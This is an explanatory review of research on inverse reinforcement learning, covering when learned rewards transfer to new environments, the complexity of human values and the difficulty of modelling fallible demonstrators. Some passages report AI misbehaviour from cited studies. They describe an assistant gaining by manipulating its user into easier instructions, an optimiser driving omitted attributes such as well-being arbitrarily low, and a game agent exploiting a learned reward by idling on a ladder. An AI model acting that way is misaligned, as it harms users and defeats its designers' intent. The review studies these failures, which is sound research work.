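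An open grid shows why the links matter. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard and every move takes the agent to a neighbouring square, the agent always moves from black to white or from white to black, so no black square is linked to a white one. A learned reward could then favour black squares over white ones without affecting behaviour, because the agent alternates between them anyway. In a new environment that lets the agent stand still, this spurious preference would affect behaviour. Fu and colleagues note that letting the agent stay put in every state of the training environment can satisfy the condition.

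The theorem doesn't fully account for random outcomes, since two actions can have the same average of f even if f varies between the states they lead to. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour built an example for another purpose that shows this. It has two states, 0 and 1, and the expert wants to be in state 1. In the first of their environments, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 and 1 with probability 0.25, whatever the agent does. The two states are linked, and the true reward depends only on the state. But because the expert's actions have no effect, they reveal nothing about what the expert wants, and a reward that penalises state 1 fits the behaviour perfectly.

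The method can still work in random environments. Fu and colleagues' test with 16 states used randomly drawn dynamics and recovered the true reward. Four actions that lead to different mixtures of states will usually prevent f from varying. But the example suggests that the agent's actions must make enough difference to what happens next, and the links alone don't ensure that.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose another condition because they consider decomposability too restrictive and hard to verify. Their condition uses P, the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy. They claim that, as γ approaches 1, a learned state-only reward equals the true one up to a constant exactly when P − I has rank |S| − 1 (that is, |S| − 1 linearly independent rows), where I is the identity matrix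 and |S| is the number of states.

Since P is usually unknown, they treat it as random. They show that in very large environments exactly one singular value of P − I is 0 and the rest lie close to 1, so the rank condition holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave the same result. They infer that disappointing transfer results, including Arnob's, come from the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than from adversarial IRL itself. They propose learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh experience, then training the new policy with one that reuses stored experience.

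The advice about algorithms may be sound, but the proof seems to have a gap. The environment in which actions have no effect meets the rank condition, but the reversed reward still fits. Zhang and colleagues assume a single best action in each state, which isn't true here, but they say their findings don't depend on that assumption. The problem is that P averages over the expert's actions, which discards the differences between the outcomes of those actions, and a preference can only be inferred from those differences.

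A random matrix may also be a poor representation of a maze. In the basic model, the agent can jump from any state to any other, whereas a body in a maze can only move to nearby places. The result extends to environments with a limited number of obstacles, and in the maze simulation the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers grew wider.

### Why one environment may not be enough

All of this assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. Skalse and Abate allow it to depend on the state, the action and the next state, and ask how much unlimited observation of an expert would reveal about it. In most of their results, the expert acts somewhat randomly. It might choose each action with a probability that rises with the action's value, or maximise its return plus a bonus for randomness.

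The expert's randomness is useful to the observer. A strictly optimal expert never takes the worse route, so its behaviour shows which route is better but not by how much. If the expert sometimes takes the worse route, the observer can infer from how often this happens how much worse that route is. If the observer models the randomness correctly and uses the learned reward in the same environment, the learned reward ranks all policies as the true one does. With a strictly optimal expert, the observer can recover the best policies but usually not the ranking of the others.

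The guarantee does not hold in a different environment. Skalse and Abate prove that if the new dynamics differ from the old in even one state, some rewards that fit the old behaviour have different best policies from the true reward. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 that tracks the worst loss from optimising one reward instead of the other. Even when the new dynamics are similar to the old, the distance between rewards that fit the same behaviour can reach the maximum of 1.

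Their illustration is a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to step right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work in the same way. One reward gives 1 point for every move with a rightward component and −1 for every move with a leftward one. Another gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, the second reward averages (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 for trying to go right, the same as the first, so no amount of behaviour there can distinguish them. Once the floor is dry and every step goes straight, an agent maximising the first reward goes right, while one maximising the second goes left.

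A change in the discount factor has a similar effect, even if the dynamics stay the same. In another of their layouts, an agent can go from a start to an end state directly or through a middle state. Suppose the middle state has a potential of −100, the others have a potential of 0, and the shaping is computed with γ = 0.9. The agent then receives −90 on entering the middle state and 100 on leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 100 is worth 90 and the shaping cancels out, so the detour makes no difference. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total is −90 + 95 = 5, so the agent may take the detour just to collect the shaping reward. A reward learned from a person can therefore fail when the machine that uses it has a slightly higher discount factor than the person.

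### What a second environment adds

One way round these limits is to watch the expert in more than one environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that depend on the state and the action, again assuming an expert that maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, and keeping the discount factor fixed. In one environment, the expert's behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping. The shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged depends on the dynamics, so observing the expert in a second environment with different dynamics will rule out some of the rewards that fit its behaviour in the first.

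Every possible reward can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each pair of state and action. For each of two environments, the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour form a flat surface through the true reward. If the two surfaces meet only at rewards that differ from the true one by a constant, the two experts together determine the reward well enough for any dynamics. Cao et al. and Rolland et al. had earlier expressed this as a condition on the rank of a matrix built from both sets of dynamics.

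Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this rank condition isn't sufficient when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations. In their two-state example, they add a second environment where one action in one state slightly affects what happens next. This satisfies the rank condition, however slight the effect. But the reversed reward still fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly, so an observer with limited data could easily accept it. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, that reward would encourage it to leave.

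They therefore measure how different the two environments are. Finite data turn each flat surface into a slab with some thickness. Two slabs that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small region around the true reward, whereas nearly parallel ones overlap far away from it too. The relevant angle is the second principal angle θ₂ between the surfaces, since the first is always zero. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, then under any dynamics the policy trained on it falls short of the best by at most

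ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem and on the bonus for randomness. All else being equal, the bound is about 66 times larger at 10 degrees than at 90.

One experiment used a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra step. The reward was learned from two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds widened the angle between the two environments, and the learned reward transferred better both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with the actions switched around.

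For a reward learned from a single expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour guarantee only local transfer. The possible shortfall grows with D² sin²θ_max, where D is the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics. So the reward is safe to use in an environment very similar to the one where it was learned. Exact transfer is impossible, even to nearby dynamics, unless the form of the reward is restricted.

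These bounds are reassuring in principle but very loose. With a discount factor of 0.9, two actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a randomness bonus of weight 1, just two of the factors in the usual version of the two-expert bound together multiply ε̂ by about two trillion. The bound also grows as the expert becomes less random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. Their experiment suggests that the angle matters in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that a realistic number of demonstrations would be enough.

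### Why the results are compatible

The theorems that promise transfer and those that deny it concern different sets of candidate rewards and different amounts of evidence.

| Result | What the reward may depend on | Environments observed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | State | One, with decomposable dynamics | To any dynamics |
| Skalse and Abate | State, action and next state | One | No guarantee for other dynamics or discount factors |
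| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, one expert | State and action, within a fixed range | One | Approximate, to similar dynamics |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, two experts | State and action, within a fixed range | Two that differ enough | Approximate, to any dynamics |

The slippery floor example shows why the form of the reward matters. The misleading reward gave different scores to a straight and a diagonal step after the same action. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's setting, the reward depends only on the state and the action, so this example can't arise.

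Capping the size of the reward makes it possible to guarantee transfer to similar dynamics, which Skalse and Abate can't do. Suppose the floor is only slightly slippery, so the agent slides along each diagonal 1% of the time. To disguise a penalty of 1 for stepping straight right, the misleading reward must now give 99 points for each diagonal, since 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 99 = 1. As the floor gets closer to dry, the required score grows without limit. A cap excludes such cases, but Skalse and Abate don't have one, and their distance between rewards ignores overall scale.

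A second environment would not remove the difficulty if rewards could depend arbitrarily on the next state. For each state and action, an observer would learn at most two averages of the reward over the possible next states, and many different sets of rewards have the same two averages. The claim that a learned reward transfers to "any dynamics" therefore relies on an assumption about what the demonstrator cares about, which behaviour alone can't confirm. Premise 3 discusses whether human values fit any of these forms.

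### Choosing which environments to learn from

Villin and colleagues let a learner choose the environments in which it sees demonstrations. The learner has a fixed set of dynamics and can ask for a demonstration in any of them. It first goes through the whole set in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then asks for demonstrations where they would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

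Their theorem for new dynamics P splits the shortfall into two terms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most of the order of

d⋆d_U/(nm) + g⊥(P)B².

There are nm demonstrations, m in each of n rounds. d⋆ and d_U describe how many aspects of the reward the learner has to estimate and how noisy the evidence is, and B limits the size of the feature weights that make up the reward. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second contains g⊥(P), which measures how much good behaviour under P depends on aspects of the reward that none of the training dynamics can reveal. Reducing g⊥(P) requires a different set of environments, because more demonstrations in the same ones don't affect it.

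To test this, Villin and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each learner 100 demonstrations and then tested it on 1,000 unseen dynamics. In the uniformly diverse training sets, a reward learned under any one of the ten dynamics transferred poorly to each of the others. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, some pairs of dynamics were much more alike than others. Each score is the worst shortfall over the unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

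| What the learner acquired | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, most informative dynamics chosen from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, two-phase method | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, all ten dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one dynamics only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloned policy, one dynamics only | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Single policy imitating experts in many dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

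The reward learned in one environment did worse than a cloned policy on both kinds of training set. This is the opposite of what premise 1 suggests, and the differences are many times larger than the standard errors. The learner with the single-environment reward trained a new policy for each new environment, but that only made it better at pursuing a partly wrong reward. These rewards could depend on the action as well as the state, so the result isn't evidence against the state-only method.

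In the table, much of the benefit on the uniformly diverse sets came from variety. A single policy that imitated experts in many environments scored 4.91 without an explicit reward, far better than the single-environment reward's 18.18. Learning a reward from the same variety reduced the shortfall further. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, variety wasn't enough. Going through all ten dynamics in turn gave a reward that scored 19.59, scarcely better than the clone's 20.01, and most of the improvement came from choosing the informative dynamics.

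In a second experiment, the expert had to reach one of three goals in a maze and wait there, and the learner could choose among 100 wall layouts. Without the first phase, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The two-phase method caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues scored these rewards on the same 100 mazes, so the result measures savings in demonstrations, not transfer to new layouts.

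For demonstrations, the learner often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random through the places it could still reach, which showed that it had no preference among them.

### Whether people supply the variety

Premise 2 therefore holds where the reward has a suitable form or the demonstrations come from sufficiently different environments. Human behaviour comes from an enormous range of circumstances, which may be enough to meet the second condition, but none of these papers checks whether it is. We have to judge that from the theorems, which require environments with the same states and actions, in which the person's choices have different consequences but the reward stays the same.

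A person's own history is the most natural place to look for similar values under different dynamics. Someone who moves to another city, loses the use of a car or comes into money faces new dynamics, perhaps with much the same values as before. But the events that change a person's life most are also the most likely to change what they want. An observer who compares only the weeks before and after a small disruption, such as a closed bridge, can reasonably assume constant values, but the dynamics are almost the same, so the angle between them is small. Longer periods include larger differences in dynamics, but a comparison across centuries also involves different people.

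Games avoid this conflict, because an experimenter can change the rules several times in an hour while the player remains the same person. This is close to the situation Villin and colleagues consider, where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect. A series of well-chosen games could probably identify what a player wants within the game. But the resulting reward scores states of the game. Someone who sacrifices a pawn or hoards imaginary grain has revealed something about winning under those rules, and connecting this with how they would treat a colleague or spend their savings requires a further assumption.

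Hypothetical questions can cover circumstances that no one has faced. An interviewer can ask the walker what they would do if the left gate, or both gates, were closed, which gives the equivalent of an unsolvable maze without building one. However, the theorems assume that the observer knows which dynamics the expert is responding to. A person told that the left gate is closed may answer as if it could be forced open or will reopen soon. People may also act differently from how they say they would, which is part of the problem of modelling human error.

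Laws, prices, climates and family arrangements vary most widely between cultures, so similar choices have very different consequences. An observer could treat two cultures as two experts, but the theorem for two experts applies only if both pursue the same reward.

The yard from the opening example shows what can go wrong when an observer mistakenly assumes that everyone shares one reward. One group of walkers has both gates and takes the left one to the bench. A second group, whose left gate is bricked up, stays on the near side. Suppose that the second group has no interest in benches and doesn't mind standing about. The observer can still explain both groups' behaviour with the alternative reward from that example, which subtracts 30 points for standing in the right-hand gate. Under this reward, the first group would take the left gate and the second would stay where it is. But the reward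 is wrong for both groups, since nobody minds the right-hand gate.

Greater variety in circumstances can make it easier to mistake two groups with different values for groups that share the same values. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's setting, a single reward fits both groups whenever the difference between their true rewards is a sum of two parts, one that behaviour in the first environment can't reveal and one that behaviour in the second can't reveal. When the environments differ enough to identify a shared reward, these sums span 2|S| − 1 of the |S||A| dimensions of the space of rewards, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. With two actions in each state, that is every dimension but one, so apart from limits on the size of the reward, almost any disagreement about values could look like agreement. With 20 states and 5 actions, it is 39 dimensions out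 of 100. Most disagreements would then leave some behaviour unexplained, but the observer might attribute this to human error.

Inferring a separate reward for each group does not solve the problem if each group has lived under only one set of dynamics, because the observer is then learning each reward from a single environment, where the guarantees are weakest. To find out whether two groups share the same values, the observer would need to see each group under varied dynamics. Those observations would already provide the variety that the comparison between groups was meant to supply.

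## Simple rewards and complex human values

Premise 3 is that human values have a form that reward-learning methods can represent. The simulated tests provide little evidence about this, because the researchers wrote the true rewards themselves and kept them short. Human values are more complicated than a reward for running forwards. The extra complexity might make transfer impossible, or it might only require more data and stronger assumptions.

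### What the simulated learners had to find

The Farama Foundation documents the standard version of the ant, the four-legged robot from the transfer tests. At each time step, the ant gets a fixed reward for staying healthy, plus its forward speed, minus a cost for large actions and a cost for contact forces. With the default weights in MushroomRL's source code for the ant, the reward is

r = 1 + v − 0.5 Σa² − 0.0005 c,

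where v is the forward speed, Σa² the sum of the squared actions and c the contact term. A learner that knew these four terms would have four weights to find. Doubling all of them leaves the best policy unchanged, so only three ratios matter.

The reward in a maze can be even simpler. If it is the negative of the distance to the goal, the learner has to find the goal's two coordinates. In the small random environments of Fu and colleagues, the learner only had to identify which of 16 states was rewarded.

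The learners weren't given the form of these rewards and had to find a function of the whole state, which for some versions of the ant contains over a hundred numbers. But the function was short, and it stayed the same when the environment changed. Researchers have since made the dynamics harder without making the goals much richer. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues still used a maze and a forward-running ant, though they added a target environment in which the ant's legs were twice as long. Even the Farama Foundation's *mo ant*, a version built for studying several objectives at once, has at most three: speed along each of two axes and a penalty on actions.

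Even the standard ant reward does not meet the conditions of Fu and colleagues' guarantee, which requires the true reward to depend only on the state. The standard reward also penalizes large actions. If their ant used a similar formula, a state-only reward could only approximate it. This probably matters little for an ant rewarded mainly for speed, but it could matter more when learning the values of a person who objects to certain actions whatever their results.

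### Four complications

Suppose that a person cares about 50 attributes of the world. The number of weights depends on how those attributes combine.

| Form of the reward | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| Distance to a goal on a map | 2 |
| The ant's four terms | 4 |
| A weighted sum of 50 attributes | 50 |
| The same sum, with an extra weight for each pair of attributes | 1,275 |
| Separate weights in each of 20 contexts | 1,000 |
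| Separate weights for every combination of 10 yes-or-no facts about the past | 51,200 |

These counts assume that nothing learned about one weight helps with another, so they exaggerate the difficulty. They still show that context and history can make learning much harder than a longer list of attributes would.

People trade some attributes for others, such as money for comfort and comfort for company. If the state description lists these attributes, it can represent the trade-offs, and a theorem about state-only rewards still applies. But the demonstrations then have to vary the attributes separately. If the more comfortable train is always the more expensive one, a traveller's choices show how they weigh the combination of price and comfort, but not what they would do if a cheap, comfortable train appeared. Villin and colleagues' bound includes a term for this problem, and observing more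 journeys on the same trains doesn't reduce that term.

*Data for IRL*, a research summary on an online forum, compares discussions of nuclear disarmament and of Covid-19 measures. Safety means something different in each, and personal freedom comes up only in the Covid-19 discussion. The post argues that a simple learner would therefore need enough data from every context, though it calls this part of its argument "armchair reasoning". One commenter doubted that context was a crucial obstacle and thought that people's planning errors and limited knowledge were much harder problems.

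A reward can represent the context c by including it in the state, as R(s, c), but transfer is harder. If no demonstration crosses from one context to another, the states in the two contexts aren't linked as Fu and colleagues' theorem requires. A learned reward could then be 5 points higher in every state of one context without affecting any observed behaviour.

Those 5 points would matter as soon as a machine could influence which context it was in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as an incentive to manipulate the context. An assistant that adds up rewards across contexts could gain by persuading its user to give it easier instructions, even if the reward is correct within each context.

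A reward that scores only the physical result doesn't depend on how that result came about. It gives the same score to a gardener who digs up a flower bed with the owner's permission and one who digs it up without asking, because both leave the same bare soil. It also gives the same score whether a candidate got a job through a fair contest or as a favour to a relative. Promises raise the same problem, because the present scene may show no sign that someone gave their word last week.

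The usual remedy is to record the relevant history in the state. In an example from *Data for IRL*, an agent fetches a key from one corner of a grid and uses it to open a chest in another. If the data don't show whether the agent has the key, a common IRL method places reward along the route and misses the connection between key and chest. A related method handles this case much better, but the post doesn't present it as a general solution.

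Adding a single marker to the state, such as "permission given", at most doubles the number of states. The guarantee for state-only rewards can still hold, provided the demonstrator sometimes had the option of asking for permission or not. Recording the entire history, however, gives each state only one predecessor, so each state is linked only to the alternatives that branch from the same moment. The condition in Fu and colleagues' theorem then fails, and the learned reward can again depend on the old dynamics. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which parts of the past the state should record.

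Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Because these values conflict, the person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were exactly equal, adding £10 to one would make the person prefer it, but it might not. A single number for each outcome can't represent this, however detailed the state description is, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

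A reward with several components can represent freedom and security separately. But the transfer theorems compare the best policy for the learned reward with the best policy for the true one, and when some options are unranked, there may be no single best policy. Someone would have to restate the guarantees, perhaps in terms of policies that no other policy beats on every component. Conflict between people raises a similar difficulty. A learner can infer a separate reward for each person if it has data on each, but these rewards don't determine what to do when people disagree.

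### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

Any practical list of the attributes people care about will be incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising such a list is harmful. In their model, a person cares about L attributes and gives a machine a reward that covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The machine increases its reward step by step and eventually reaches the maximum.

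If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. The machine lowers these attributes only because doing so frees resources for the ones it scores.

In the paper's example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true total is the sum of the four, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and lets the others fall to 0, for a total of 14.1. The loss is limited because letting diversity or well-being fall below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

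The main theorem covers cases where the loss has no such limit. For example, suppose designers care about watch time x and well-being y, with a true total of 4√x + y, and x + y can't exceed 10. Extra watch time is worth less and less, while each unit reduces well-being by one unit. The machine's reward is x alone.

| Watch time | Well-being | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 |
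| 25 | −15 | 5 |
| 100 | −90 | −50 |

Optimisation helps at first and then does more and more damage. If well-being couldn't fall below 0, the machine would have to stop at a watch time of 10, with a true total of 12.6, only slightly worse than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete reward leads to arbitrarily bad results if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and some technical conditions are enough to meet the second requirement.

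The theorem matters for transfer because a change in the environment can remove the lower limit on an attribute. The walker's reward, for example, could safely omit flowers until someone planted some by the gate. Reward transfer then trains a new policy to maximise the learned reward, which is the kind of optimisation the theorem describes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold constant the attributes its reward omits. Any gain in reward is then a real gain, but it's hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for a person to revise the reward at regular intervals so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement as long as the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond. The second remedy doesn't produce a reward that stays valid by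 itself, because it works by replacing the reward before it fails.

### When the reward mistakes means for ends

A reward can also go wrong by including too much. People often judge a situation by what it will lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* studies learners that treat this expected future reward, which reinforcement learning researchers call the value of a state, as if the state were rewarding in itself. It defines the mixture as

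r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV,

apart from changes of scale and added constants. Here r is the true reward, V the value and β the degree of conflation.

The paper's main example has three states. In the common state the agent scores 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. In the next state it loses 1 point but can reach a goal worth M points. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step.

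The middle state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. Its value is about 18.6 points higher than the common state's, so if β is 0.07, its learned reward is about −0.93 + 0.07 × 18.6 = 0.37. An agent can get this learned reward on every step by staying there, whereas completing the round gives only about 0.20 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

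Potential shaping doesn't cause this failure, because it subtracts the bonus for entering a state when the agent leaves it. Here, the agent keeps the bonus for as long as it stays in the state. The failure can happen even if the world doesn't change. It occurs when highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and when valuable but unrewarding ones are easy to stay in.

The paper shows how a learner could arrive at such a reward. A standard method asks people to compare short clips of behaviour and assumes they add up the rewards within each clip. If people also consider where a clip ends, and each clip lasts only one step, the method learns the value instead of the reward, even with unlimited data. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two. As a practical case, the paper cites an agent that other researchers trained on a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent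 had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. But the theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example, and the paper leaves a more general result to future work.

An example with money shows the effect a change in the world can have. Suppose a person cares only about meals. In a day, they can either earn 10 coins or grow 3 meals in a garden. A meal costs 1 coin, so they work and buy 10 meals. A learner infers a reward of 1 point per meal eaten and, wrongly, half a point per coin held at the end of the day. The price of a meal then rises to 10 coins.

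| Plan for the day | Meals, old price | Learned score, old price | Meals, new price | Learned score, new price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work and spend the coins | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Work and keep the coins | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tend the garden | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At the old price, the learned reward leads to the right plan. At the new price, it leads the machine to earn coins and keep them, so the person gets no meals. The true reward would lead it to the garden and provide 3 meals. The learned reward even does worse than a cloned policy, which would keep working and spending and so provide 1 meal.

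The learner can avoid this mistake if it sees the price of meals change enough to alter the person's choice. On a day when meals cost 4 coins, wages would buy only 2 meals and the person would choose the garden. A learner that valued each coin at half a point would expect them to earn the coins and keep them. That single observation would expose an error that years of shopping at the old price would not.

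### The case against a reward for human values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the problem is more basic than missing attributes or misread means. They call the usual approach preferentist because it treats preferences as the basic facts about what people value. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons, using concepts such as honesty, health or beauty. From a preference alone, we learn only that someone ranked one option above another. Unless we also know the person's reasons, they write, we are unlikely to model how the preference extends to new options in ways the person would endorse.

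This directly challenges portable values. Two people may both choose the quiet café, one to avoid noise and the other because the waiter is a friend. A reward that scores that café highly fits both choices, but if the waiter moves to a noisy café across the road, only his friend should follow him. A long enough list of features could include both noise and friendship, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that many evaluative concepts aren't observable features. To judge whether an action was helpful, for instance, someone has to work out what the person being helped was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it.

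A more general utility function, which scores whole histories instead of adding up rewards for separate moments, avoids some of these limits. It can represent a kept promise without a special marker, but it is harder to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One explanation is that the shopper prefers apples. Another is that the shopper assigns a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. The second explanation fits the data perfectly but doesn't help predict the next shopping trip. Restrictions that rule out such explanations also limit what the function can represent.

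They accept that rewards can work well in narrow contexts such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where people are usually willing to weigh one consideration against another. They also say that reward functions are useful partly because they are compact, but they object to using one as a complete account of what a person values. For a general assistant, they would aim for standards that suit its role and that the people affected would negotiate.

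Because people leave some options unranked, no single-number reward is exactly right. Some such rewards could still be close, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that utility functions may represent preferences approximately. An approximation could be good enough to rely on if its errors stayed small after the world changed, but neither their argument nor the simulations establish whether they would.

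### Short descriptions in the right concepts

How complex a rule is depends partly on the language used to describe it. "Don't hurt anyone" is a short rule for someone who knows what hurting is. Written as a function of the pixels in a camera image, it would be enormously long, because people can be hurt in many ways that look nothing alike. Human values might therefore be fairly compact once a learner has the right concepts, and learning the weights might take no more data than a moderately difficult robotics task.

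The concepts could also help with transfer. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, we judge whether an action is helpful by inferring the goal and then checking whether the action advanced it. This procedure still applies when people acquire new goals, whereas a list of helpful actions would need new entries. The argument against simple features is therefore also a reason for some optimism, provided that a machine can learn the procedure.

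Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may supply part of what is needed, because they appear to learn how people use evaluative words by imitating human text. In 2024 the researchers considered language models too unreliable to model people on their own, and proposed building their knowledge into a more structured account of human decisions. In that account, a person evaluates the options under separate concepts, weighs the results against one another where possible, and then decides.

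This means the concepts must capture some of what the reward would otherwise have to. If a machine's concept of harm doesn't cover a new kind of injury, the machine won't count that injury as harm, even if its reward gives harm the correct weight. The reward's form will have transferred, but its meaning will be too narrow.

### Do human-like representations help?

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether a learner does better when it groups actions as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or rescuing a swimmer only because she was flirting. For each of ten qualities, including morality, fairness, honesty and loyalty, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100. Another 200 people judged how similar pairs of actions were.

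The researchers then obtained similarity scores for the same pairs from 20 language models. They measured each model's agreement with people by rank correlation, where 1 means that both order the pairs identically. The highest agreement was only about 0.40, for GPT-4, and the lowest was 0.06. A simple learning program used each model's scores as a fixed measure of which actions were alike. The program chose among 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds, receiving a slightly noisy version of the average human rating after each choice. It then had to choose well among the other 25 without further feedback.

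Programs with more human-like similarity scores generally chose better among the unseen actions. The correlation between similarity to people and average rating was 0.63 for morality, 0.61 for integrity and 0.35 for fairness. It was positive for all ten qualities except difficulty, where it was −0.24. Wynn and colleagues suspect that an action's difficulty depends too much on the individual's abilities for an average rating to reflect a shared judgement.

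A correlation across language models could arise because the more human-like models are better in other respects. To check this, the researchers gradually adjusted each model's similarity scores towards human scores, and performance improved for every model. This makes it more likely that the representation itself was responsible. The similarities between training actions and unseen actions mattered most. For morality, the correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers measured agreement only on pairs of one training action and one unseen action.

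This partly supports the reply about concepts. The unseen actions came from the same collection as the training actions, so the program wasn't tested in a changed world. It also received ratings directly rather than having to infer values from behaviour. The researchers averaged the ratings, which removed most of the conflict between people before learning began. They acknowledge that their raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States and that a few ratings can't fully capture morality.

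### A price or a barrier

For bounded tasks, complexity mostly means that transfer requires more varied demonstrations, to cover more attributes and contexts. A few well-chosen markers can represent the history that matters. Shared values reduce the number of demonstrations needed. As *Data for IRL* observes, nearly everyone objects to hurting others unnecessarily, so a learner needn't learn this separately for each person. Good concepts could reduce the number further.

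Even with more records of past behaviour, a learner can't infer how people would settle a comparison they have never made, or how much weight they give an attribute that never varied. People might settle the comparison through negotiation or further reflection, but they would then be forming new values, and until they do, the learner has nothing to infer. The unknown weight can remain hidden until the environment changes. In the maze, researchers knew the reward was complete because they had written it. Nobody has a comparable list for human values, so someone who adds attributes and contexts to a learned reward can't tell how many are still missing.

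## Optimal demonstrators and fallible people

The demonstrators in the simulated experiments were programs that pursued the true reward, in some cases with a known amount of randomness, so they behaved almost exactly as the learner assumed. The learner may infer the wrong reward because it has too little data or the environment is uninformative, but not because its model of how the demonstrator makes decisions is wrong. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence for premise 4, that human behaviour reveals human values through a model of humans that researchers can specify.

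People forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and act on false beliefs. Skalse and Abate point out that human demonstrations differ observably from artificial data produced under the standard assumptions, and they don't expect anyone to build an error-free model of humans. They add that how much these errors matter depends on what IRL is used for. The inferred reward needs to match what the demonstrator wanted if the aim is to find out what a person wants, but not if the aim is to imitate behaviour, as long as the reward improves the imitation.

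### One behaviour, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the most general version of the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so more data can't help.

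Several very different pairs fit the behavior of the walker who takes the left gate to the bench. The reward in that example, R, adds 10 for reaching the bench and subtracts 1 for each step.

| What the walker is like | Reward | What a machine that maximises this reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the highest return | R | Goes to the bench by the shortest open route |
| Seeks the lowest return | −R | Stays away from the bench and keeps walking |
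| Acts from habit, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything at all |

All three explanations predict the walker's steps perfectly, even after someone bricks up the left gate. A walker who seeks the lowest return under −R takes the same route as one who seeks the highest return under R, and a walker who acts from habit may have a habit for closed gates too. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem, a second environment narrows down the reward because the planner is known, but here we don't know the planner, so the second environment rules out none of the three explanations.

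Armstrong and Mindermann prove, in what they call a trivial proof, that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. They combine this with an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that if a machine can't rule out any reward, then whatever it does, its shortfall under at least one possible reward is at least half the largest shortfall it could have had.

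This part of the argument is sound, but it allows every conceivable planner, including ones nobody would believe. Any set of data has countless explanations, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. The argument is much more interesting if that preference doesn't help to rule out the implausible planners.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs to a program for (p, R) turns it into a program for (−p, −R), where −p does with any reward what p would do with that reward's negative. The two programs are almost equally long, so we can't distinguish a person's reward from its opposite by preferring shorter programs.

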